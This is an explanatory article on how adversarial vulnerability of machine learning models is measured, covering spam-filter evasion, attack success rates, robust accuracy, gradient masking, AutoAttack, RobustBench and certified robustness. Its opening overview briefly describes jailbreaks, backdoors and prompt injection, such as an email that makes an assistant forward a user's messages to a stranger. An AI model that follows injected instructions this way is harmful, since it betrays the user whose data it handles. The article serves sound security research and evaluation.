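# Metrics for how easily a trained machine learning model can be attacked, and whether they predict real attacks

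## What a vulnerability metric measures

Training a machine learning model means adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. People use such models to sort email, recognise faces, flag malicious software and, with language models, answer questions and carry out tasks. Anyone who would gain from a model's mistake can search for inputs that cause one. A vulnerability metric is a number that measures how easily they would succeed, such as how many words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter, or what share of harmful requests a chatbot answers. Researchers use these metrics to compare models and defences. Whether the metrics also predict real attacks is a separate question from how to compute them.

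### The main attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate attacks on a finished model from attacks during training. The main attacks on a finished model are these:

- In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier.
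- A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse, for instance by dressing the request up as role-play.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes: an email might make an assistant forward the user's other messages to a stranger.
- Membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is already a breach of privacy if the data came from patients with a rare disease.
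- Data extraction gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, such as somebody's phone number.
- Model theft rebuilds a model, or a working equivalent, from its answers to queries, as researchers have done with several online prediction services.

Attackers can also plant a weakness before the model is finished:

- Poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from; around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to spoil the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter.
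- A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in training, such as a small patch that makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen label to any picture containing it.

### The threat model

The difficulty of each of these attacks depends on the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Spam filters illustrate how much the difficulty can vary.

In their 2005 conference paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek attacked two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give every word a weight, positive if it suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail, and block a message when the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, based on how often the word appears in each kind of mail, while the maximum entropy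 filter tunes all the weights together to separate the two kinds.

The spammer adds innocent words to each message. Lowd and Meek's vulnerability score is the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. They rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam was 1 above the threshold, which means the weights of the added words must sum to −1. If those words have an average weight of −w, the score is 1/w words.

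They tried attackers with different access. One got no feedback from the filter and guessed at good words by comparing public text, such as news articles, with public collections of spam. Others could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. These are the best results for each:

| What the attacker can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, with no feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
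| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send about 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The filters' weights are the same in every row, but naive Bayes scores 112 or 29 depending on the attacker. It is more vulnerable than the other filter to a spammer who guesses, but less vulnerable to one who has test messages. Which filter is more vulnerable therefore depends on the attacker.

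How much effort an attacker can put in also matters. Lowd and Meek pointed out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

All of these are black-box attacks, made without access to the model's parameters. A white-box attacker can read them. Lowd and Meek did not run a white-box attack, but their published weights give a lower bound on the number of words it would need. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter is −0.1329, so even a spammer who could read every weight would need at least eight words. In the maximum entropy filter it is −0.6346, so the spammer would need at least two. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers assume it to test a model against the worst case. They call anything in between grey-box,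 such as an attack by someone who knows a model's design but not its parameters.

An attacker who can neither read a model's parameters nor send it many test messages can still use a transfer attack, which is prepared on a different model, the surrogate, and then used on the real one. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) compares transfer attacks with white-box attacks, which use the filter's own weights, on the same spam filters. The transfer attacker trained a surrogate on only 500 emails and then sent the altered spam to the real filter. The paper measured the share of spam the filter still caught when its threshold was set to wrongly block 1% of legitimate mail. A transfer attacker who knew which words the filter looked at could get through almost every time by changing at most 20 words. In a parallel experiment on malicious PDF files, the transfer attacker had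 to add more to each file than the white-box attacker did to reduce detection to a similar level.

### Success rates

Lowd and Meek's score measures the attacker's effort, whereas most metrics fix the effort and count the successes. For example, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes an earlier black-box attack, DeepWordBug, which makes small changes to the characters in a message. It cut a classifier's accuracy on emails from the company Enron from 99% to 40%. When a test specifies the largest change allowed, called the perturbation budget (ε), the model's accuracy under attack is called its robust accuracy.

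For language models, the usual metric is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack goals or attempts judged successful. Suppose a tester tries each of ten harmful requests ten times, and the model answers each request on only one of those tries. The success rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of goals, so an "attack success rate" is ambiguous unless the tester specifies which share it is.

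Someone also has to judge whether an attack succeeded. This is easy for a spam filter, which either blocks a message or lets it through, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of opinion. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the field has become less precise about what counts as a successful attack. The early image tests had a clear goal (a wrong label), a clear limit (for example, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range) and a clear measure (accuracy). With language models, the attacker may usually type anything, "harmful" has no formal definition, and the judge is often another language model. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. Rando and colleagues also report a more optimistic view, that the problems have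 become messier because researchers now work on real security instead of toy versions of it.

### The model and the system around it

People who attack a product rarely face the model alone. Filters may check its inputs and outputs, and the company may change the model or the filters without notice, so outside testers often cannot tell which version they are testing, as Rando and colleagues observe. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that with older kinds of model, too, researchers attack the model alone, while real attackers have to get through the whole pipeline, which is harder. But the paper adds that real attackers need not keep their changes too small for people to notice, as researchers usually do, and this makes attacks easier. A laboratory score can therefore overstate or understate how easily a product can be attacked.

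The spam filters, for example, can be protected by measures outside the model. Attacks that use test messages work only if the spammer learns which ones got through. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) notes that withholding all feedback, including error codes and non-delivery reports, easily defeats these attacks. On Lowd and Meek's figures, that would raise the number of words a spammer must add to get past the maximum entropy filter from 9 back to 149, without changing the model. Withholding feedback would not help much if the spammer could open an account behind the same filter.

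A filter's vulnerability also depends on whether its operator retrains it. Lowd and Meek's strongest attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After they retrained both filters on data that included some of the altered spam, both again blocked about as much as before the attack. But they did not let the spammer search for new words after the retraining, and they wrote that they could only assume, and hope, that filters would retrain faster than spammers could adapt.

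The system around a model can also add weaknesses. If a developer connects a language model to someone's email and gives it tools, a successful prompt injection can make it send private messages to a stranger. A test of the model alone would not measure that risk.

### Predictive validity

Lowd and Meek warned that nobody can know how effective a spam filter is until it is in use. Any score computed before then is at best a prediction. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome that is measured separately. To check it, researchers need to score several models, measure the outcome for each model without relying on the test that produced the score, and compare the scores with the outcomes.

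*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* tested a measure that earlier researchers had suggested for judging linear filters, which is how evenly a filter spreads its weight over words. If no word counts for much, a spammer has to change many of them, and evenness can be measured without running an attack. The experiment trained 200 linear classifiers and compared the evenness of each with the average number of changes a simulated attacker needed. Across these classifiers, the correlation was almost zero. Even a high correlation would not have shown that evenness predicts how hard a filter is for real spammers to evade, because the attacks were simulated.

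*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness to attack, lists eight assumptions that the work it covers relies on but never explicitly validates. The most consequential, according to the review, is that a fixed set of attacks represents safety. Another is that success in capture-the-flag contests, which are practice hacking exercises, predicts what an attacker can do to production systems.

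### Predicting the order and predicting the rate

A score can be good at one kind of prediction and useless for another. This table uses invented figures to show the share of attack attempts that succeed against four models, first in a test and then in two hypothetical scenarios after deployment.

| Model | Test | In use, version 1 | In use, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 1% | 27% |
| B | 26% | 2% | 29% |
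| C | 28% | 3% | 25% |
| D | 30% | 6% | 26% |

In version 1, the test ranks the models correctly but overstates their rates by a factor of 5 to 24. In version 2, every rate is within four percentage points of the true one, but the two models that looked safest are the two worst.

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. With n models and no ties, the usual formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. In version 1, the correlation is 1. In version 2, every model is two places off, so Σd² is 16 and the correlation is −0.6. Four models are too few to prove much, since a random ordering would be correct one time in 24.

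Someone choosing between the four models mostly needs their ranking, but a bank deciding whether any of them is safe enough to handle customer accounts needs the attack success rate, and probably the number of successful attacks to expect in a year. That number depends on how many people try to attack the model, which can't be measured by testing the model.

### What the scores could be checked against

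The easiest way to check a vulnerability metric is to compare it with the results of a stronger test. Researchers take models that already have scores and attack them again with newer methods, or with attacks adapted to each model. These tests are repeatable, but they only show whether one laboratory measurement predicts another.

Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models, so a model could score well against an automated attack only because the attack was weak.

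Attacks on commercial products also involve the system around the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a surrogate of Proofpoint's email protection and used what they learned to get past the actual product.

Most people who ask about real attacks mean incidents in which someone attacked a system because they wanted the result. Of the outcomes a metric could be checked against, recorded incidents of this kind are the scarcest, and many entries in the catalogues do not qualify. MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, includes evasions of several commercial malware detectors, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these were researchers' demonstrations and did not lead to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS,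 and sets aside a category in which academics attacked realistic or even live systems without malice. It is unclear who else would want to carry out those attacks, and so how much risk they represent.

Real attackers also tend to use simpler methods than the ones researchers measure. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes a similar gap for systems that detect network intrusions. Many research attacks on these systems use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the model's output. Outsiders cannot read a deployed detector's gradients,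 and the paper cites an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using them to evade one. Incidents in which attackers simply crop or blur an image are therefore weak evidence for or against a score based on gradients.

Some attacks also go unnoticed. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driver's licences past ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. We can't calculate a success rate from a count of detected attempts, because we would need to know how many people got through and how many tried in total.

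## Measuring classifiers by attacking them

A researcher who attacks a classifier in a laboratory can count every attempt, whereas nobody knows how many people tried to fool ID.me's face checks. Researchers usually test an image classifier by changing each picture slightly, in whatever way is most likely to cause an error, and counting how many pictures the model still labels correctly. The result depends on which changes count as slight and on how good the attack is.

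### The size of a change

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. Many of these tests use CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it is stored as 3,072 numbers.

An attack adds a positive or negative amount to some or all of these numbers. A norm turns the list of changes, δ, into a single size:

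- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σδᵢ²), which is the straight-line distance between the two pictures.
- The L0 norm, as image researchers often use it, is the number of pixels that changed at all.

Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the original 255 steps.

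Different norms allow different changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount, which gives an L2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. That is more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single number by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids. Spread evenly over the image, the same L2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per number. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, calls the L2 budget the weaker threat.

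### From the smallest perturbation to robust accuracy

For a picture x with the correct label y, the smallest perturbation is the size of the smallest change that makes the model f give a wrong label:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) defines a network's robustness as the average of r(x) divided by the size of the picture x. If the network already gets the picture wrong, r(x) is 0. Otherwise, r(x) is the L2 distance from the picture to the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer switches to another label.

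Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs for which r(x) is greater than ε. Suppose a model classifies five pictures correctly, and the smallest perturbations that change their labels are 0.5, 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. An ideal attacker with a budget of 4 can change the labels of the first two, so robust accuracy is 3/5. With a budget of 8, the attacker can also change the third, so robust accuracy is 2/5.

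Pictures that the model misclassifies without an attack also lower its robust accuracy. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which tests attacks that change only a few pixels, defines robust accuracy as the percentage of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. If the example included a sixth picture that the model misclassified without an attack, the model's scores would be 3/6 and 2/6.

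The security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy against every possible budget. For the five pictures, it starts at 100% and drops to 80% at 0.5, 60% at 2, 40% at 5, 20% at 9 and zero at 12. The area under the curve is 5.7. This equals the average smallest perturbation, r(x), because each picture adds a strip one-fifth high and r(x) wide.

Comparing models at a single budget can be misleading because their curves can cross. If a second model had a smallest perturbation of 6 for all five pictures, it would score 5/5 at a budget of 4, against the first model's 3/5, but 0/5 at a budget of 8, against the first model's 2/5. Gomes found a crossing between two real models, a published one designed for fast training and a simpler one trained to resist changes of up to 16/255. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the published model scored 49.5% and the simpler one 38.0%, but at 16/255 the published model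 scored 15.5% and the simpler one 23.0%. All the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 pictures, so the second gap is not much larger than sampling noise.

Most papers still report results for only one attack budget, but *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports them at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how accuracy falls as the budget grows.

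### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Computing r(x) exactly for a large network is usually impractical, so researchers run an attack that searches for a change within the budget ε. If the attack succeeds, r(x) is at most ε. If it fails, the picture may be safe at that budget, or the search may have missed a change that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In the example, an attack that missed the change of size 5 would give a robust accuracy of 3/5 at a budget of 8, when the true value is 2/5. A lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee, which the next section covers.

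White-box attacks usually search using the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient shows which small changes to the picture would increase the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction, as large as the budget allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within the budget.

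A model's measured robust accuracy depends on the choice of attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in the documentation of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. They attacked one model on the same 50 pictures at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 58% under PGD, 54% under an improved version of PGD, and 52% when a second improved version was added.

### Gradient masking

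Some models score well because their gradients are useless to an attacker. Gomes calls this gradient masking and distinguishes it from real robustness, where the decision boundary is further from the image. With masking, the boundary can be as close as in an undefended model, but the gradient points in the wrong direction, so a gradient-based attack misses it.

Gomes's clearest example is a model trained on pictures that FGSM had altered. Training on attacked pictures, known as adversarial training, is the most widely studied defence. This model, however, suffered catastrophic overfitting, meaning it learned to resist the one-step attack it trained on but not stronger ones. On its training pictures, it scored 96.5% against FGSM, slightly above its 95.0% without an attack, and 0% against PGD with the same budget.

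The gap was also large on new pictures. These are Gomes's results for four models at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives the results for AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training, with catastrophic overfitting | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
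| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |

If FGSM were the only attack used, the overfitted model would look twice as robust as the one trained with PGD. An iterative attack such as PGD can also overstate robustness. For Adversarial Interpolation, AutoAttack succeeded on nearly half of the test images on which PGD had failed.

Researchers can look for several signs of masking, most of which Gomes takes from earlier work:

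- **Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows.** A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a true security evaluation curve can never rise. Another of Gomes's models scored 77.0% against FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255.
- **An attack with no budget fails on some pictures.** It should always succeed, because it could turn every picture the same shade of grey. Unlimited PGD still left Adversarial Interpolation with 4% accuracy.
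- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well. But a black-box attack reduced the overfitted model to 2%, while FGSM left it at 73%.
- **An iterative attack does far better than a one-step attack.** Gomes adds this sign, though less confidently than the others.

Gomes also tried to measure the degree of masking by comparing the directions in which FGSM and PGD change a picture. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the PGD-trained model scored 0.72, while the overfitted model and the model with ordinary training both scored 0.07. A low value therefore cannot distinguish a masked model from an undefended one. A low value is more useful as a warning about a model that has already done well against a weak attack.

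Defenses can mask gradients unintentionally. *Auto-ART* describes a 2025 finding that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can do so at some settings.

### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that does not depend on how well each tester tunes an attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

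- The first is Auto-PGD, an improved PGD that adjusts its own step size, using cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training.
- The second is Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels. It uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which compares gaps between the model's scores for different labels and so still works when those scores are very large.
- The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label.
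- The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes to square patches and needs no gradients.

The tester chooses the norm and the budget, and the other settings are fixed. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. *Auto-ART* reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than before in all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

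*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* argues that the variety of attacks in AutoAttack, and Square Attack in particular, makes it unlikely that masked gradients inflate the results. Gomes's figures suggest some caution about relying on gradient-free attacks alone, because another gradient-free attack left Adversarial Interpolation at 73.0% accuracy, almost the same as PGD. AutoAttack's four attacks together can also miss changes that fool a model. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack that did better on 16 of 20 defended models.

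A stronger test also takes longer. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, describe Auto-PGD as very effective but computationally demanding when it targets particular labels, and as faster but weaker when it accepts any wrong label. AutoAttack is still the usual choice, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the reference benchmark, RobustBench.

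### The RobustBench rules

RobustBench ranks published models by robust accuracy and lets anyone download many of them. It began in 2020 because researchers had published thousands of papers on robustness and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
2. It always gives the same output for the same input, with no randomness.
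3. It does not run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies something.

RobustBench explains that defences outside these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, although it acknowledges exceptions with provable guarantees. A fixed test needs such rules because it isn't adjusted to each defence. An adaptive attack is, so it may work where AutoAttack fails, but it takes a lot of time and differs from one defence to the next. RobustBench argues that, if models follow some restrictions, a standard test can mostly estimate their robustness accurately without adaptive attacks.

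Anyone can submit an attack stronger than AutoAttack, and the leaderboard ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any accepted attack has produced. It also flags models for which AutoAttack's result may be unreliable.

### The leaderboard

These are the best results in RobustBench's four main contests as of spring 2026, with the average robust accuracy that Bunzel calculated from the AutoAttack results. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

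| Dataset and budget | Best model, no attack | Best model, robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 46.69% |

A CIFAR-10 model with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of pictures correctly without an attack and none under attack. The best CIFAR-10 model at L∞ 8/255 loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy when attacked, so the attack succeeds on 21% of the pictures the model had classified correctly.

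The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from a 2024 study of scaling by Bartoldson and colleagues. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. The study's smaller network scored 71.59%. The previous leader, from 2023, used 50 million synthetic images and scored 71.07%. Scale also helped an earlier method, whose score rose from 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images to 70.69% with a larger network and 50 million images. These comparisons change both network size and the amount of data, so they don't show how much each contributed.

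Progress was fastest at the start. These are the best CIFAR-10 results at L∞ 8/255 among entries dated up to each year:

| Year | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 list are from 2024, so the lack of a later record may partly reflect a lack of submissions.

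Small leads on the leaderboard mean little. The top two ImageNet models are 0.12 percentage points apart. If the test uses 5,000 images, as in the documentation's example, that is a difference of six images.

The upper-bound problem has also changed how models rank. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack alone would put MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. MeanSparse is Bartoldson and colleagues' model with an added component that removes small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench lists it second, at 73.10%, because an attack that used an approximate gradient for the added component fooled the model on more pictures. The CIFAR-100 version fell from 44.78% to 42.25% in the same way, so it also lost first place on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and therefore calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

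The correction was larger for another model, which added a block intended to improve stability to an existing network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the new model's robust accuracy was 71.28%, an apparent gain of almost five points. But an attack prepared on the original network and transferred to the new one reduced that figure to 64.20%, which suggests that the block had not made the model more robust.

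Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. Where Bunzel could find the accuracy of the same architecture with ordinary training, the robust version was worse by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that chose a robust model would have this lower accuracy even if no one ever attacked the model.

### What a fixed norm leaves out

A real attacker has no reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255. The stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier changed a small part of each picture by much more than an L∞ budget of that size allows. Physical attacks also have to work from different distances and angles, in different light and through different cameras. A pixel budget does not measure this property of an attack, which *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls physical robustness.

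Training against one kind of change may not help with another. Croce and colleagues tested a standard model and three L∞-robust ones on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The standard model got 74.4% right, while the robust ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%, so the L∞ ranking did not hold in fog. Fog is an unusually bad case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across the types of damage in that test set. One L∞-trained model averaged 82.82% across them, compared with 73.46% for the standard model.

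Models do worse when an attacker can choose among several kinds of change to a picture. *Auto-ART* summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across those attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. This standard is severe, because a model fails on a picture if any one of the attacks works, but an attacker needs only one to work.

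A norm is also a poor measure of what a person would notice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The same L∞ budget allows more total change in a larger picture. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changing each by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1. That is 3.5 times the maximum for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even though each number changes half as much.

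Robust accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) criticises the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose label changes under attack, for the same reason. Mistaking one dog breed for another counts as much as failing to recognise a stop sign, and 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs. The paper proposes counting an attack as successful only if the old and new labels differ in meaning by more than a chosen amount. It also ranks each model's possible labels by confidence before and after an attack. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation, almost always just swapped the top two labels, and in 10,000 pictures it never pushed the original label below third place. PGD pushed it much further down. DeepFool may therefore produce some of the mildest mistakes, even though it best measures the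 distance to a mistake.

The main reply to these criticisms is that a fixed norm makes results comparable. Researchers can test models from 2018 and 2024 on the same pictures with the same budget, and anyone can check the result or submit a stronger attack. No equally simple definition covers every physical or meaningful change an attacker might make. RobustBench adds that L∞ and L2 are the most studied settings, and that robustness to them has been useful for other purposes, including adapting models to new tasks and resisting some kinds of change not used in training.

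A bad score on a test that uses tiny pixel changes is better evidence about real attacks than a good score. If tiny changes break a model, an attacker who can make those changes and larger ones will do at least as well. But a model that resists tiny changes may still fail when the attacker has more freedom.

A good score against AutoAttack is some evidence that a model will resist other attacks of the same general kind. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared AutoAttack with black-box attacks on a range of defended image classifiers. Models that resisted AutoAttack better generally also resisted the black-box attacks better, but this was not true among the four most robust models. The best of them, which AutoAttack fooled on 25.48% of pictures, did worse against black-box attacks than the other leading models. The paper attributes this to the model's design, which combines a robust model with a standard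 one. Black-box attackers often prepare their attacks on standard models, so the changes they find are more likely to work on the standard part.

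## Certified bounds and scores computed without an attack

For a given picture and kind of change, a certifier proves mathematically that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the model's answer. This rules out every such attack within that radius, including ones nobody has invented yet, which a failed attack cannot do.

Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the result of an attack is an upper bound. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks that are easier to certify, puts the two together:

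certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The five pictures in the previous section had smallest perturbations of 0.5, 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. Suppose a certifier proves radii of 0.3, 1, 3, 6 and 10 for them, and an attack fails to find the change of size 2. At a budget of 4, certified accuracy is 2/5, accuracy under attack is 4/5, and true robust accuracy is 3/5.

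A low certified accuracy can mean that the model is weak or that the proof is too conservative. Exact certifiers always determine whether a harmful change exists, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods work on larger networks but sometimes fail to certify a picture that is safe.

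### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. g makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. It draws the noise for each pixel value separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that f gives a noisy copy the most likely label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change with an L2 size below R can alter g's answer, where

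R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

A change of that size could alter one number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 64% of its range, or all 3,072 numbers by about 2.9/255 each. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 size of up to 1.74. Certifying a picture against all of those changes with the same noise would require p_A to be above 99.97%.

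The formula works because changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that f must give similar proportions of labels in both. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would be worst for the defender. With two labels, it is a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and the probability of the original label falls from p_A to

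Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64 in the example. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

For a neural network, p_A can only be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A. They then set p_B to 1 − p_A. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time.

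More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, with noise of σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of pictures right without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it got 44% right without an attack but had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3.

The guarantee covers g, not f, so getting the protection requires classifying many noisy copies of every picture. Cohen and colleagues had g return no label when the vote was too close. This happened for 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies of each, and for 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker could make it happen much more often by changing pictures until the top two labels were almost tied, and the certificate does not rule this out.

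### Networks with a limited slope

The other common way to certify a large network is to limit how quickly its outputs can change. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and chooses the label with the highest score. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, defines the margin as the top label's lead over the runner-up. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a quantity can change per unit of change in the input. If the top label's lead over every other label has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the certified radius is at least the margin divided by L. With a margin of 2 and an L of 10, no change to the input smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer.

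For an ordinary network, the smallest L that anyone can prove is usually so large that the radius is close to zero. Researchers therefore design networks to have a small L. Unlike smoothing, this approach needs no random sampling, so its certificates have no sampling error.

These networks are still much less accurate than the best models that researchers test only by attack. In a comparison in *LipNeXt* (2026), AOL Large had the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 108/255 (about 0.42), with 49.0%. Its accuracy without an attack was 71.6%. LipNeXt's own networks did better at smaller budgets but not at this one. The best model on RobustBench scored 84.97% under attack at a slightly larger L2 budget of 0.5, and 95.54% without an attack.

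The 36-percentage-point difference is between two different models, so it does not measure how much the proofs underestimate robustness. The models' accuracy without an attack already differs by about 24 points. Of the pictures each model classified correctly without an attack, AOL Large was certified on 68%, while the RobustBench model withstood AutoAttack on 89%.

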